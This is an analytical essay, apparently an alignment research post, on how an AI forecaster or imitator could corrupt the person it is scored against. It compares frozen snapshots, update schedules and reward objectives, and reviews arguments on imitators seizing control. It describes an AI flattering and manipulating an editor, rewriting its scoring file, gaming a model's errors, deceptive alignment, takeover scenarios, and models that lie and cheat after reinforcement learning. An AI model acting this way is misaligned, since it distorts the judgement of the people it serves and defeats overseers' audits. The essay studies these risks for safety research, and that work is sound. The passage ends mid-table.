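To calculate how the editor would have developed without the notes, the journal needs a good theory of how notes affect her. It could avoid needing one by picking a date before the first note, say 1 January, and scoring every later forecast against what she would have decided on that date. For this it would keep a snapshot, which is a record or model of her as she was then.

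Armstrong and colleagues compare targets using an envelope. If designers tell a system to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, and it properly follows this instruction, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope now. A snapshot is this kind of target. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own, much as the notes can shape the living editor's next decision. In the calculated form of counterfactual evaluation, they ask for the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the system on. The system could still write in the envelope, but that would give it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

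*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a notation for such choices. In its notation, θ_t is a person's state of mind at time t, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges things. A system that maximises "real-time reward" scores each event as the person judges it at that moment (θ_t), while one that maximises "initial reward" scores every event as the person would have judged it at the start (θ_0). Initial reward resembles current-utility optimization, except that it fixes the date of the person's state of mind rather than the date of the scoring program.

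### Answers, models and emulations

The simplest snapshot is a stored set of answers. The journal might keep 500 decisions that the editor made on borderline papers last year and score the system on forecasting them. The system can't change those decisions, but there is no stored answer for a paper that arrives tomorrow. A system that has already seen the answers can also recall them instead of forecasting, so the journal would have to hold some back, and would eventually run out of unseen ones.

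For each new paper, a learned model of the editor can estimate the probability that the editor of 1 January would have accepted it. The journal can then score forecasts with the formula used earlier for a model-based reward, except that the probability no longer changes when the living editor does.

Hibbard designed a system around a model of this kind, though it was meant to serve people's values, not to imitate anyone. In the first of its two stages, a program watches people for a set period and learns a model of them and their surroundings. It takes no other action and makes no predictions about what people will do with the model. Hibbard proves that the program can't gain by reporting a false model, because its score depends only on how well the model fits a history that is already over.

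In the second stage, another system acts in the world and uses the model to judge the possible results. Hibbard first has it ask each modelled person to rate their own future life from 0 to 1. That would reward the system for altering the people, so he has their earlier selves give the ratings instead. The system runs two copies of the model, one at the earlier date and one at the later. The earlier modelled person explores the later world through an interactive display before rating it. The utility function therefore has three arguments: the history from which the system learned its model, the date of the people who judge, and the future they are judging. Altering people later can't change how their earlier selves respond to the same future.

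The most ambitious kind of snapshot is an idealised emulation, a simulation of the person with much more time to think. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) offered a precise version. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying how to find the right values instead of specifying the values themselves. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the basic definition, that the utility of a world is how good the person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

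The proposal starts from a mathematical model of one human brain and puts it in a simulated environment where it can reflect for centuries. In the discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano explains that the simulation then outputs a number, which the AI tries to control. The AI only has to reason about what the simulation would probably output, not run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining n as the number of primes below some enormous number, which is definite but very hard to compute. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

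Cole Wyeth proposes a method closer to ordinary machine learning in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Designers who can't scan a brain could train a program to imitate one person until it effectively emulated that person. Wyeth suspects this is the only way to align a smarter agent with a particular human.

### What the snapshot rewards

Suppose the journal scores forecasts against an accurate model of the editor as she was on 1 January, when she accepted 60% of borderline papers. Influencing her decisions then no longer improves the score. An honest forecast of 0.6 scores −0.673, while flattering her and forecasting 0.95 scores −1.229. These are the same scores as on withheld papers without carry-over.

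Suppose she reads widely, improves her judgement and has good reasons for accepting 95%. A system that matches the snapshot still forecasts 0.6, so it averages −0.531 on her real decisions, when it could have averaged −0.199.

If the editor now accepts 65% of papers, forecasts of 0.6 score only 0.005 below the best possible average. The shortfall grows to 0.09 if she accepts 80% and to 0.33 if she accepts 95%. A snapshot of someone who changes slowly can therefore stay useful for a long time. The journal has to look at this shortfall rather than the raw score. Forecasts of 0.6 score better on an editor who accepts 95% of papers (−0.531) than on one who accepts 60% (−0.673), so an outdated snapshot could appear to be improving.

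### A file in place of a person

Freezing the target also changes how a system could cheat. Its forecasts are compared with a file, so the living editor no longer affects the score. To raise the score without forecasting the snapshot better, the system would have to tamper with the reward channel by altering the file, the scoring program or the records.

An auditor can detect this by keeping a sealed copy of the original snapshot:

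| What the system does | Forecast | Recorded score | Score from the sealed copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts honestly | 0.6 | −0.673 | −0.673 | 0 |
| Persuades the living editor | 0.95 | −1.229 | −1.229 | 0 |
| Rewrites the snapshot to accept 95% | 0.95 | −0.199 | −1.229 | 1.030 |

When the journal scored forecasts on the editor's real decisions, persuading her improved the score and left no gap for the auditor to find. Now persuading her worsens the score, and the manipulation that does improve it leaves a gap of 1.03. This seems to be the strongest argument for snapshots. The journal can copy a file, lock it away and check it every month for changes, but it can't do any of this with an editor.

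Current-utility optimization also works better here. Its proofs need a private, uninformative and state-based rule, and the living editor's standards fitted that description badly. A snapshot in a locked file doesn't decide which papers appear, and any later changes to the file say little about how the field will develop. If the system judges every future forecast by the snapshot it has now, it gains nothing by planning to rewrite it. (If the journal published the snapshot, authors would start writing for it, and it would no longer be private.)

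Scoring against the file only works if the file is a good substitute for her. Locking it away doesn't correct any errors it had when the journal made it.

### Influence before the date

At the rate of persuasion assumed earlier, if the editor had already read 90 notes when the journal took the snapshot, the snapshot would show her accepting 89% of papers. Every later score would be measured against that figure as if it were her uninfluenced standard.

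A system that was already running could even gain by influencing her before the snapshot. Suppose the journal announces that it will take the snapshot on 1 June and use it to score the next 1,000 papers. If the system gets her to accept 95% by then, it can average −0.199 on those papers instead of −0.673, a total gain of 474 points. It would keep that gain even if she went back to 60% on 2 June, whereas with a living target it would have to keep her persuaded.

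The journal can prevent this by taking the snapshot before it switches the system on. Hibbard's first stage comes close, because the program that learns the model doesn't act. But the program needs data on how people respond to an AI, so Hibbard has separate assistants talk to them while the program observes. Each assistant talks to one person and has no contact with the other assistants, so none can build a model of society as a whole. That limits how dangerous they could be, but an assistant could still influence the person it talks to, and the learned model would then include the effects.

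### Exploiting the model's errors

Even a carefully made model will be wrong about some papers, but a forecaster that copies its errors usually does little harm. If the model gives 0.7 where the editor of 1 January would have given 0.6, the system forecasts 0.7. Scored on her own decisions, that forecast would have done only 0.023 worse on average than 0.6.

The errors matter more when a system searches for outputs that the model rates highly. Suppose the journal also wants useful notes, so it has the modelled editor rate 1,000 drafts and sends the one with the highest rating. Suppose too that the ratings contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. If all the drafts are equally useful, the chosen draft's rating will be about 3.2 points higher than a typical draft's, on average, though it is no more useful. If the drafts' usefulness varies as much as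 the errors do, the average gap will be about 4.6 points, and only half of it will reflect a difference in usefulness.

Systematic errors are worse. If the model always overrates notes that contain a certain phrase, the system can put the phrase in every note. The living editor might get tired of it or ask a colleague about it, but the frozen model will keep overrating it. This is gaming, not tampering. The auditor's sealed copy contains the same error, so it gives the same score.

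*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a similar objection to Christiano's proposal. It uses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, to argue that even a good approximation of the right utility function could lead to very different results when an AI maximises it. It also argues that each simplification in the brain model is an ethical choice. Hunger makes people less charitable, which might be a reason to leave it out, but being able to feel hunger may also be part of why people care about suffering. The journal would face a milder version of this choice if its editor rejected more papers late on Friday afternoons because she was tired. An accurate snapshot of her would include that tiredness, though people submitting papers might prefer to leave it out.

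An AI can influence an emulation without ever contacting it. If the emulated person thinks about what the AI would do with each possible answer, their answer depends partly on how the AI tends to behave. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* worried that an AI could use this to steer the person towards an answer that was easy to maximise. One reply was that the emulation should take no input from the AI and output its result blindly. But once the emulated people understood enough, they might decide that modelling the AI was useful and drop this precaution. The AI could then corrupt the imitation target by influencing the emulated person inside the snapshot.

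### Questions the person never faced

A new statistical method appears in March, and by summer a third of borderline papers use it. The editor had never seen such a paper on 1 January, so a set of her answers stored then doesn't cover them. A learned model of her will still give a probability, but nobody can check it against what she would have decided on 1 January, because she has since learned about the method.

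Wyeth hopes that an emulation would do better, because people use the same brain for new tasks as for old ones. A model trained only to predict someone's actions may not contain anything like that brain. Wyeth discusses Yudkowsky's comparison of such a model to an alien actress, who would have to be smarter than a person to predict what that person will do. Predicting the editor under a log score can take much more computation than behaving like her, because the program has to work out how likely each possible decision is instead of just producing one plausible decision. Training might therefore produce a capable predictor that matches her on familiar papers and does something else on unfamiliar ones.

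Wyeth's remedy is to make prediction easier by giving the program recordings of the person's brain activity. Up-to-date recordings might reveal a choice the person had already made, so the program would get increasingly old ones as training went on. Wyeth also advises training the program from scratch instead of starting with a large existing model, so that it probably wouldn't begin much smarter than the person. In the comments, Dai was sceptical because machine learning systems are notorious for failing on cases unlike their training data. Wyeth replied that they are rapidly getting better at handling such cases. Experiments can measure how accurately current models reproduce particular people, but experiments on cases like the training data can't settle this dispute.

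If the journal lets the modelled editor read about the new method, she will begin to learn, and the snapshot will be only a starting point. Wyeth expects an emulation made once to drift from its original unless it keeps studying the original. Christiano's idealised emulation would have centuries to drift. One participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* imagined someone shut in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question, who might become resentful and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano answered that a person with unlimited computing power would first create pleasant surroundings and some company. But he agreed that the person's values might change in other ways. For example, people who realised they were hypothetical might start to care more about hypothetical people.

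A definition can also be precise but unusable. The same discussion considers replacing the brain data in Christiano's definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that the data determines but from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. The definition would still pick out the same person, but an AI that had only the definition couldn't even infer that the person would object to torture. Christiano suggests an AI could learn about the definition by watching people or asking them questions. The living person would then be a source of evidence about a fixed target, as in value learning.

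### What happens to the living editor

Scoring against a snapshot removes the reward for changing the editor but adds no penalty for doing so. If the system's notes happen to be persuasive, she will still drift from 60% to 89% over 90 notes. The system's score will stay at −0.673 throughout, so the journal can't use it to detect the drift.

The system is indifferent to the living editor only because the journal uses the snapshot to score forecasts alone. If the journal used the snapshot to judge what happens in the world, as Hibbard does, the living editor would be part of what was judged. For example, if the journal rewarded the system whenever her decisions would have pleased the editor of 1 January, the system would have a reason to keep good arguments from her, as a current-utility system that plans around future changes does.

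Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In their example, an AI can repeatedly expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximises real-time reward over more than two steps will always expose him. One that maximises initial reward will leave him alone if he wasn't a conspiracy theorist to begin with, but will keep exposing him if he was, because his initial self wants it to. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user likes while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even if he would later have come to question them.

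The list of people whose snapshots count can also create incentives. Hibbard fixes it at the earlier date so that the system doesn't gain by creating new people who are easier to please. People who die stay on the list with a rating of 0, because removing them could give the system a reason to cause the deaths of people who are hard to satisfy.

### Refreshing the snapshot

Hibbard nevertheless thinks designers have to update the values from time to time. People's values will change as they become better educated, and he asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He considers a system that serves outdated values a bigger risk than one whose values can change. He also proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that maximises a utility function won't choose to replace it. He therefore builds the updates into the design, so they happen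 whether or not the system would choose them under its current values.

Updating brings back the incentive to influence people if the system benefits from scores after the update. Suppose the journal takes a new snapshot of the editor every 250 papers. If the system gets her to accept 95% before an update, it gains 0.474 points on each of the next 250 papers, or about 118 points. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies the general problem of a system that can steer what it learns while it is still learning its values. Hibbard's system would avoid this if, at each step, it judged the whole future by its current values, because it wouldn't count the benefit of being judged by different values later.

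Training can also limit how far ahead a note's benefit reaches. If it credits each note only with the scores on the next 50 papers, only the notes on the last 50 papers before an update can gain credit by changing her. But at the earlier rate of persuasion, 50 notes could move her from 60% to 82%. Carroll and colleagues consider the length of this horizon a useful but imperfect control, since shortening it can create other incentives to influence people.

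Another option is to subtract the best average score that anyone could get on the current snapshot. A perfect forecaster would then score 0 whether the editor accepted 60% or 95% of papers, and would gain nothing by making her more predictable. This fails if the system can't match her judgment. Suppose she checks proofs that the system can't follow, and the snapshot reproduces her decisions almost perfectly. The system's forecasts of 0.6 then score about 0.67 below the best average. If the system gets her to count experiments instead, the next snapshot will count them too, and the shortfall will disappear.

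The journal could choose between several rules for updating:

| When the journal updates the snapshot | Whether the system can gain by changing the editor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Not after the original date | Forecasts go out of date |
| On a schedule, from her latest decisions | Yes, through the next snapshot | Accidental changes become part of the target |
| Whenever her decisions move away from the snapshot | Yes, and it can also trigger the update | The same, and updates come at the worst times |
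| After a long break without notes | Only through changes that outlast the break | She goes without help |
| On a schedule, with a new system each time | No, if training gives the old system no credit for the new one's scores | The new system inherits any changes the old one caused |
| Only for changes that her earlier self would approve | Only through changes that the old snapshot approves | The old snapshot may judge badly |

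Scheduled updates with a new system each time look like the most practical choice for a forecaster, especially if the journal takes each snapshot after a break. They let the target follow good changes without rewarding any one system for causing bad ones. They don't stop gradual drift, so the journal would still need to compare each snapshot with the original.

Asking her earlier self to approve the changes is meant to tell good changes from bad ones. The editor of 1 January would probably welcome learning to spot a statistical error and object to being flattered. However, if the modelled editor had to read the notes to decide, the flattery would sway an accurate model just as it swayed her. The journal could instead show the model the resulting decisions, which is closer to Hibbard's method of letting earlier people look at later outcomes.

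It is also unclear how much people's earlier selves would approve of the later changes in their values. A commenter on Wyeth's post said that their own values had changed over ten years and that a faster copy would diverge quickly. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the changes in their values. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, because the people endorsing the changes already have the new values.

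A person's earlier and later selves can also disagree in either direction. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. His earlier self would approve of the change and his later self would regret it. Requiring both selves to approve would rule this out, along with flattery that only the later self likes, but a strict enough rule of this kind can rule out almost everything. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences should count over time, and found that each either risked rewarding undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing.

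## The view that an imitation learner has no reason to change anyone

Withheld episodes and snapshots are worthwhile only if an imitation learner would otherwise gain by changing the person it imitates. On another view, an ordinary imitation learner would gain nothing, because training teaches it to do what people do and gives it no further aim that a more predictable editor would help it achieve.

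Cohen and Hutter defend a version of this view in *AI Magazine*, though their subject is human extinction. They argue that a system that caused extinction would be a poor imitation of people in two ways, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few people who gained it would accept extinction. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so they think anyone who predicts that it will cause a catastrophe has to justify every step of the scenario.

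One reader objected that nobody has ever had the chance to take control of humanity, so past behaviour can't show what people would do with it. The same reader still expected imitators to be safe, because copying people seemed unlikely to give a system that much power. The argument has a more basic limit in the editor's case, because people flatter editors all the time. A system could talk her into accepting 95% of borderline papers without doing anything a person wouldn't do. If an imitator has no reason to change her, the reason must be how it gets its score.

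### Nothing to gain from a finished record

Suppose the journal trains the system on the editor's decisions from last year, which no note can change. Two systems that forecast equally well would get the same score, even if only one of them could also persuade editors.

Cohen and Hutter have in mind training that teaches a neural network to give more probability to what people did in past situations.

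Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, does the same with huge amounts of text. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay that is otherwise pessimistic about controlling future AI, points out that this is very unlike human imitation. If the next letter in the text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" there. People copy each other selectively, because they want to. Someone might take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does. A pretrained model copies without any desire to, so it seems to follow that it doesn't want people to become easier to copy either.

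The argument from finished records is very strong, but it shows only that this training never rewards influence. It doesn't show what the trained system will do once it starts working beside the journal's editor. Harmful aims might develop for other reasons, and Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments that such aims would develop.

### A predictor that seizes control to predict better

One of these arguments, which Cohen and Hutter trace to a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, starts with the claim that a system can forecast the editor well only if it chooses what to think about, such as the proofs, the citations or her mood. Some part of the system must make these choices with the goal of an accurate forecast. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity and its resources, so a capable enough part would try to get that control. Making the editor more docile might be a small first step.

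Cohen and Hutter reply that this reasoning suits long-term goals better than a goal as short-term as making one forecast. Their main answer is about how the part would model its own choices. It could use a narrow model, which might predict, for example, that checking the citations first will improve the forecast, but would cover nothing after the computation ends. It could also use a broad model, which includes how its choices might affect the world through the physical computer it runs on.

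Both models explain everything the part has observed so far. Engineers build computers so that a running calculation doesn't affect the outside world, and whatever happens after the forecast is irrelevant to the part's goal. But the broad model needs additional rules for effects that have never occurred. If learning favours simpler explanations, the part will use the narrow model and will then have no reason to look for ways to influence anyone.

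Cohen and Hutter argue that a system doesn't get the broad model just by learning to predict people well. Such a system must know a great deal about the Earth, including the computer, but a description of the Earth covers only what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, the part also needs to know what would happen if it did something else. That takes rules connecting each possible choice to the description, and the laws of physics don't supply them.

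An accidental side effect could still give the part information about the outside world, but Cohen and Hutter think this is very unlikely in a normally working computer. Their reply seems convincing for a system trained on finished records. But it depends on the claim that nothing after the forecast matters, which is false if the editor reads the system's output before she decides.

### Whether a system aims at its reward

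Discussions of reward tampering often assume that a system tries to get as much reward as it can. In an exchange with Demski, a commenter called this a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. Reward strengthens whatever processes inside the system led to it, but reward need not become the system's goal. On this view, designers should ask which sequence of rewards would give a system good values, and they don't need an elaborate framework to stop it from hacking its sensors. Similarly, a score for imitation could shape an imitator without making a high score its goal.

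Demski agreed that a reinforcement learner isn't by definition a system that tries to control its reward. But Demski argued that no feedback counts against a system that does try, because a system with an accurate model of whatever delivers the reward will predict the reward at least as well as an equally capable system with the goal the designers intended. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) similarly argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent may conclude that the reward was itself the goal, and that "no observation can refute that". They list imitation learning among the recent approaches to avoiding this problem, but have concerns about all of them.

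The commenter replied that timing might help, because if a system came to value diamonds before it knew anything about its training, later training might have little effect on its values. Demski tentatively disagreed, saying that the order of the evidence may not matter much in deep neural networks, although this could be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Demski also warned that designers who train a system to leave its own circuits alone might not notice that it could still manipulate people.

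Both sides seem partly right about the editor. Suppose training on last year's decisions could produce either a system that only forecasts her decisions or one that also has the goal of making its forecasts match them. As Demski says, the score can't distinguish the two, because their forecasts are the same. Only the second system would flatter her if it got the chance. Cohen and Hutter's appeal to simplicity is a reason to expect the first, because the added goal doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

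Suppose the system sends notes, and training credits each note with the scores that follow it. If flattering notes lead to better scores, training strengthens the habit of writing them. This can happen even if the system doesn't want a high score or know that it is being scored. The commenter's account of reward therefore doesn't rule out target corruption and, if anything, explains how it could develop without anyone aiming at it.

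### Copying someone who makes plans

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger suggested how dangerous aims could arise even from finished records. People make plans, so a flexible system that imitates their decisions well should learn something like their planning process, though probably not exactly. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a certain distance ahead, but the system imitating them learns to plan without that limit. Such a system could have reasons unrelated to its score for influencing people.

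For example, the editor might plan one issue at a time. A system that planned for the journal's next fifty years could make nearly the same decisions about papers while also trying to win over her likely successors.

Krueger was very unsure how much this mattered. Small mistakes in imitating someone might be harmless, and designers might be able to rule out models that plan. But the person may know things that the system doesn't, and without that knowledge the system might arrive at a very different way of making the decisions.

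Cohen and Hutter restate the worry this way: "achieve this in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would", so a system might learn the simpler idea and take control of humanity to make sure it succeeds. They answer that human behaviour is full of evidence against the simpler idea. For example, people who spend hours on the wording of a paper are trying hard, but they don't try to take over the world to improve their chances. A system capable of taking over the world should be able to tell the two ideas apart.

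A system might instead learn that people plan perfectly in a few special situations and with ordinary human ability everywhere else. Cohen and Hutter call this a curiously cumbersome model of the data. They also reject the idea that a system could settle on perfect planning just because it is close to the right answer. If a small change would improve the model's fit, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it.

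In another discussion, Krueger called a similar reply a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was. A neural network might learn in bursts, so it might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits people put on their plans, and it could be dangerous in the meantime.

The reply works best against large errors. A planner trying to take over the world would mispredict almost everything people do, but one that was slightly more persistent than the editor would be much harder to rule out. If the editor sends a reminder to 50% of the reviewers who don't answer her, and the system learns 55%, the error lowers its average log score by only about 0.005 per reviewer. It would take about 600 unanswered messages for the records to favour the correct figure by 20 to 1. An error this small may well be harmless, as Krueger allowed, but a system that was a little too persistent with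 everyone could still have a noticeable effect.

### When the imitator works beside the person

Finished records are the setting where the view is most secure, and this includes reinforcement learning on finished records, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Online learning is different because the system's outputs can reach the person while it is still learning from them. None of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer is about this situation:

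| Argument | How an imitator might become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | A part that directs its thinking seizes control to predict better | That part will model only its own computation |
| Cartesian demon | It concludes that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and copies the harmful "mistakes" they plant | The data have a simpler explanation without the beings |
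| Simplicity of optimality | It learns perfect planning instead of human planning | People's behaviour shows that they don't plan this way |
| Character destiny | It continues a story in which an AI takes over the world | A human author couldn't write a plan that would really work |
| Rational subroutine | It learns to reason about means and ends, and that reasoning takes control | Working out a plan doesn't carry it out |
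| Deceptive alignment | A hidden planner imitates people well until training ends | Training would wear the planner away |

The attention director comes closest to target corruption, because it influences the world to improve its predictions. But the reply assumes that nothing that happens after the forecast affects its accuracy. Cohen and Hutter make a similar assumption in another reply, about deceptive alignment, where they say the hidden planner "never observes the neural network impact the real world". Both assumptions fail if the editor reads the system's notes and the system then learns from her decisions.

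Simplicity may then favour the broad model. Suppose a flattering note takes effect at once, and the system sends one for half of the borderline papers. The editor accepts 95% of the papers with a note and 60% of the rest. If a model leaves out the notes, its best forecast is 77.5% for every paper, which gives an average log score of −0.533. A model that includes their effect averages −0.436. After 100 papers, the evidence would typically favour including the notes by a factor of about 17,000.

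Cohen and colleagues, in their work on online imitation, mention a starting rule that halves a model's probability for each additional bit in its program. A factor of 17,000 would make up for about 14 extra bits, and 1,000 papers would make up for about 140. A system that learns how notes affect her won't necessarily use that knowledge to persuade her, since persuading her also depends on how it chooses its notes.

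The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed doesn't choose actions for their effects. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. It asks the person with whatever probability is left over. Suppose the journal let this imitator decide on papers itself, and its three plausible models assigned probabilities of 60%, 65% and 70% to the editor accepting a paper. It would accept with probability 60%, reject with probability 30% and ask her the remaining 10% of the time.

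As long as the correct model stays in the set, the imitator acting alone never takes an action with a higher probability than the person would. In the travel agency example, if all the models start out equally likely, the chance that the correct one ever drops out is at most about 5 in a billion. (The combined system can still differ a little from the person. If 60% is correct for the editor, the journal would accept 66% of such papers once her own decisions were included. This gap shrinks as the models come to agree.)

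Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person acting the whole time, its probability stays limited when the imitator acts instead. The person's choices can depend on everything that has happened so far, so in principle the result covers changes in the person too. For example, the event could be the editor accepting 95% of next year's borderline papers.

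The proof, however, requires one of the models to be exactly right about the person, including how she responds to the imitator, and Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic. It also requires that neither she nor anyone else react differently to an action because the imitator chose it, so it wouldn't cover an editor who gave a machine's decisions special weight.

The limit is also very loose. With the numbers from the travel agency example, it falls below 100% only for events with a probability of less than 1 in N, where N has more than twenty billion billion digits. The imitator did far better in 20 runs, and none of the agency's clients left. The design is still reassuring for a system whose every output imitates the person, but the journal's system also writes its own notes, and nothing limits those to what the editor would have written.

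The view doesn't apply to reinforcement learning on a live person's reactions, as with Cursor's suggestion model, because that training favours whatever outputs bring more reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all current cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learners kept close to a purely predictive model during training. The argument for pure imitators therefore doesn't directly cover them.

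*Foom & Doom 2* argues that most of a language model's ability still comes from imitation. In its partly invented example, pretraining raises the chance of a correct proof from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 30%. Pretraining would account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement. But the reinforcement learning rewards success by whatever means the model finds, and the essay cites reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones. It predicts that imitation will offer less reassurance as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning.

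## The objection that no uninfluenced person exists

A more sceptical view is that no uninfluenced person exists, although the dispute over whether an imitator would change anyone assumes there is one to protect. The editor as she was on 1 January had already learned her standards from supervisors, colleagues and the papers she happened to read, and nobody calls that corruption. The journal therefore has to say which changes in an editor are legitimate before it can complain that the notes corrupted her.

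Target corruption can include good changes as well as bad ones. Take the editor who checks proofs that the system can't follow. The notes could change her in two ways:

- **They teach her a better rule.** They explain a statistical test that catches errors she used to miss, and she adopts it.
- **They wear her down.** They are so long and so frequent that she gives up on the proofs and counts experiments instead.

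The system can both run the test and count. Suppose either change raises its average from −0.673 to −0.199, as counting experiments did earlier, while she still accepts about 60% of papers. An auditor would then get the same figures for both editors, but most people would want the journal to allow the first change and prevent the second.

### People change anyway

The philosopher Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that values can change because of outside forces, from within, or with no specific cause. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The editor's preferences about borderline papers are weak or uncertain, so her standards might shift as she decides on them, even if nobody sends her a note. Asking about her standards could shift them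 too, because people's stated preferences depend partly on how a question is worded.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's judgements change when nobody is trying to persuade them. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The 404 people analysed changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was harder.

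Some of these people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, as the worn-down editor does. So a journal that saw its editor's rule getting simpler couldn't conclude that the notes were the cause. Keswani and colleagues think AI systems should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or distraction, but add that people's choices alone are poor evidence of how and why they changed.

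*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that conversations with AI shifted people's moral judgements and that the shifts persisted for 14 days.

A ban on all influence would rule out good notes, and a permanent snapshot of the editor's views would hold her to ones she had outgrown. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

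### A separate judge for each state of mind

Many training methods assume that a reward or utility function describes people's preferences well, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out. Carroll and colleagues keep the reward function but let it change. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. They then add the person's state of mind, θ. An action a taken in state s now leads to a new state of the world and a new state of mind, with probability

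T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, so a person can score the same step differently after their state of mind changes. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In such a situation, designers have to choose which state of mind's reward function to use for each step.

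In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then scores being left alone at −100 and further nudges at 100. If the trainer leaves her alone, she stays tired.

Suppose there are three steps and Diana judges each one as she is at the time. Constant nudging scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving her alone scores 3 × 10 = 30. The best plan is different under some of the other objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare:

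| Objective | Who judges | Best plan for a tired Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Diana as she is at each step | Nudge (100 against 30) |
| Final reward | Diana as she ends up | Nudge (300 against 30) |
| Initial reward | Diana as she started | Leave her alone (30 against −300) |
| Natural shifts | Diana as she would have been without the trainer | Leave her alone (30 against −300) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Diana at each step, but the trainer may not alter how she develops | Leave her alone |
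| Myopic reward | Diana as she is now, looking one step ahead | Leave her alone (10 against −100) |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Diana the designers pick | Depends on their choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible Diana, each of whom must find the plan at least as good as inaction | Leave her alone |

The journal faces the same choice. Scoring forecasts on the editor's latest decisions is like real-time reward, a snapshot is like initial reward, and calculating what she would have decided without any notes is like natural shifts.

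Real-time and final reward give the system the most direct incentive to influence people. Initial reward, natural shifts and myopic reward don't lead it to influence Diana when she is tired, but each can favour bad influence in other cases. For example, a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which users like at first but which later makes them distrust its recommendations. Constrained real-time reward rules out influence by definition, but in most of the examples it also prevents the system from doing anything else.

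Unambiguous desirability is strict because it requires a person's approval in every state of mind the system could bring about. Suppose the editor, if the notes wore her down, would find the statistical test even more tedious than the proofs. Her objection in that state would stop the system from teaching the test, even if the notes never wear her down.

The most awkward problem for any formula is that Diana's case has the same numbers and structure as that of Bob, the man whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. No objective can get Diana off the couch without also making Bob a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right behaviour. Designers could in principle add the information that distinguishes the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that they could get all of it from people in practice.

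Similarly, the journal can't tell the taught editor from the worn-down editor by the score alone. It would have to look at what the notes said and how the editor responded to them.

*Constructive Alignment*, published two years later, proposes governing how preferences change instead of maximising any one set of them. But someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation, so the proposal seems mostly to move the difficulty to that decision.

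### Choosing between earlier and later selves

Philosophers have studied the same problem in decisions such as whether to become a parent. L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes someone's values. A person might prefer a child-free life now but know they would prefer being a parent if they adopted a child. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul holds that such decisions have no rational basis.

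In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew describes a person as a collective of selves with different values. The self who makes a decision makes it on behalf of all of them, and so should give the others' values some weight.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) applies this to governments that "nudge" people by changing how they present a choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the idea popular, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given time to reflect and all the relevant evidence. Paul and Sunstein later noticed a flaw in this test, since the nudge may itself create the values that lead the person to approve of it.

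Asking people both before and after looks like an easy repair. Pettigrew's second case below shows why it can fail. The numbers are how much a person values each life:

| Case | When they are asked | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before | 12 | 8 |
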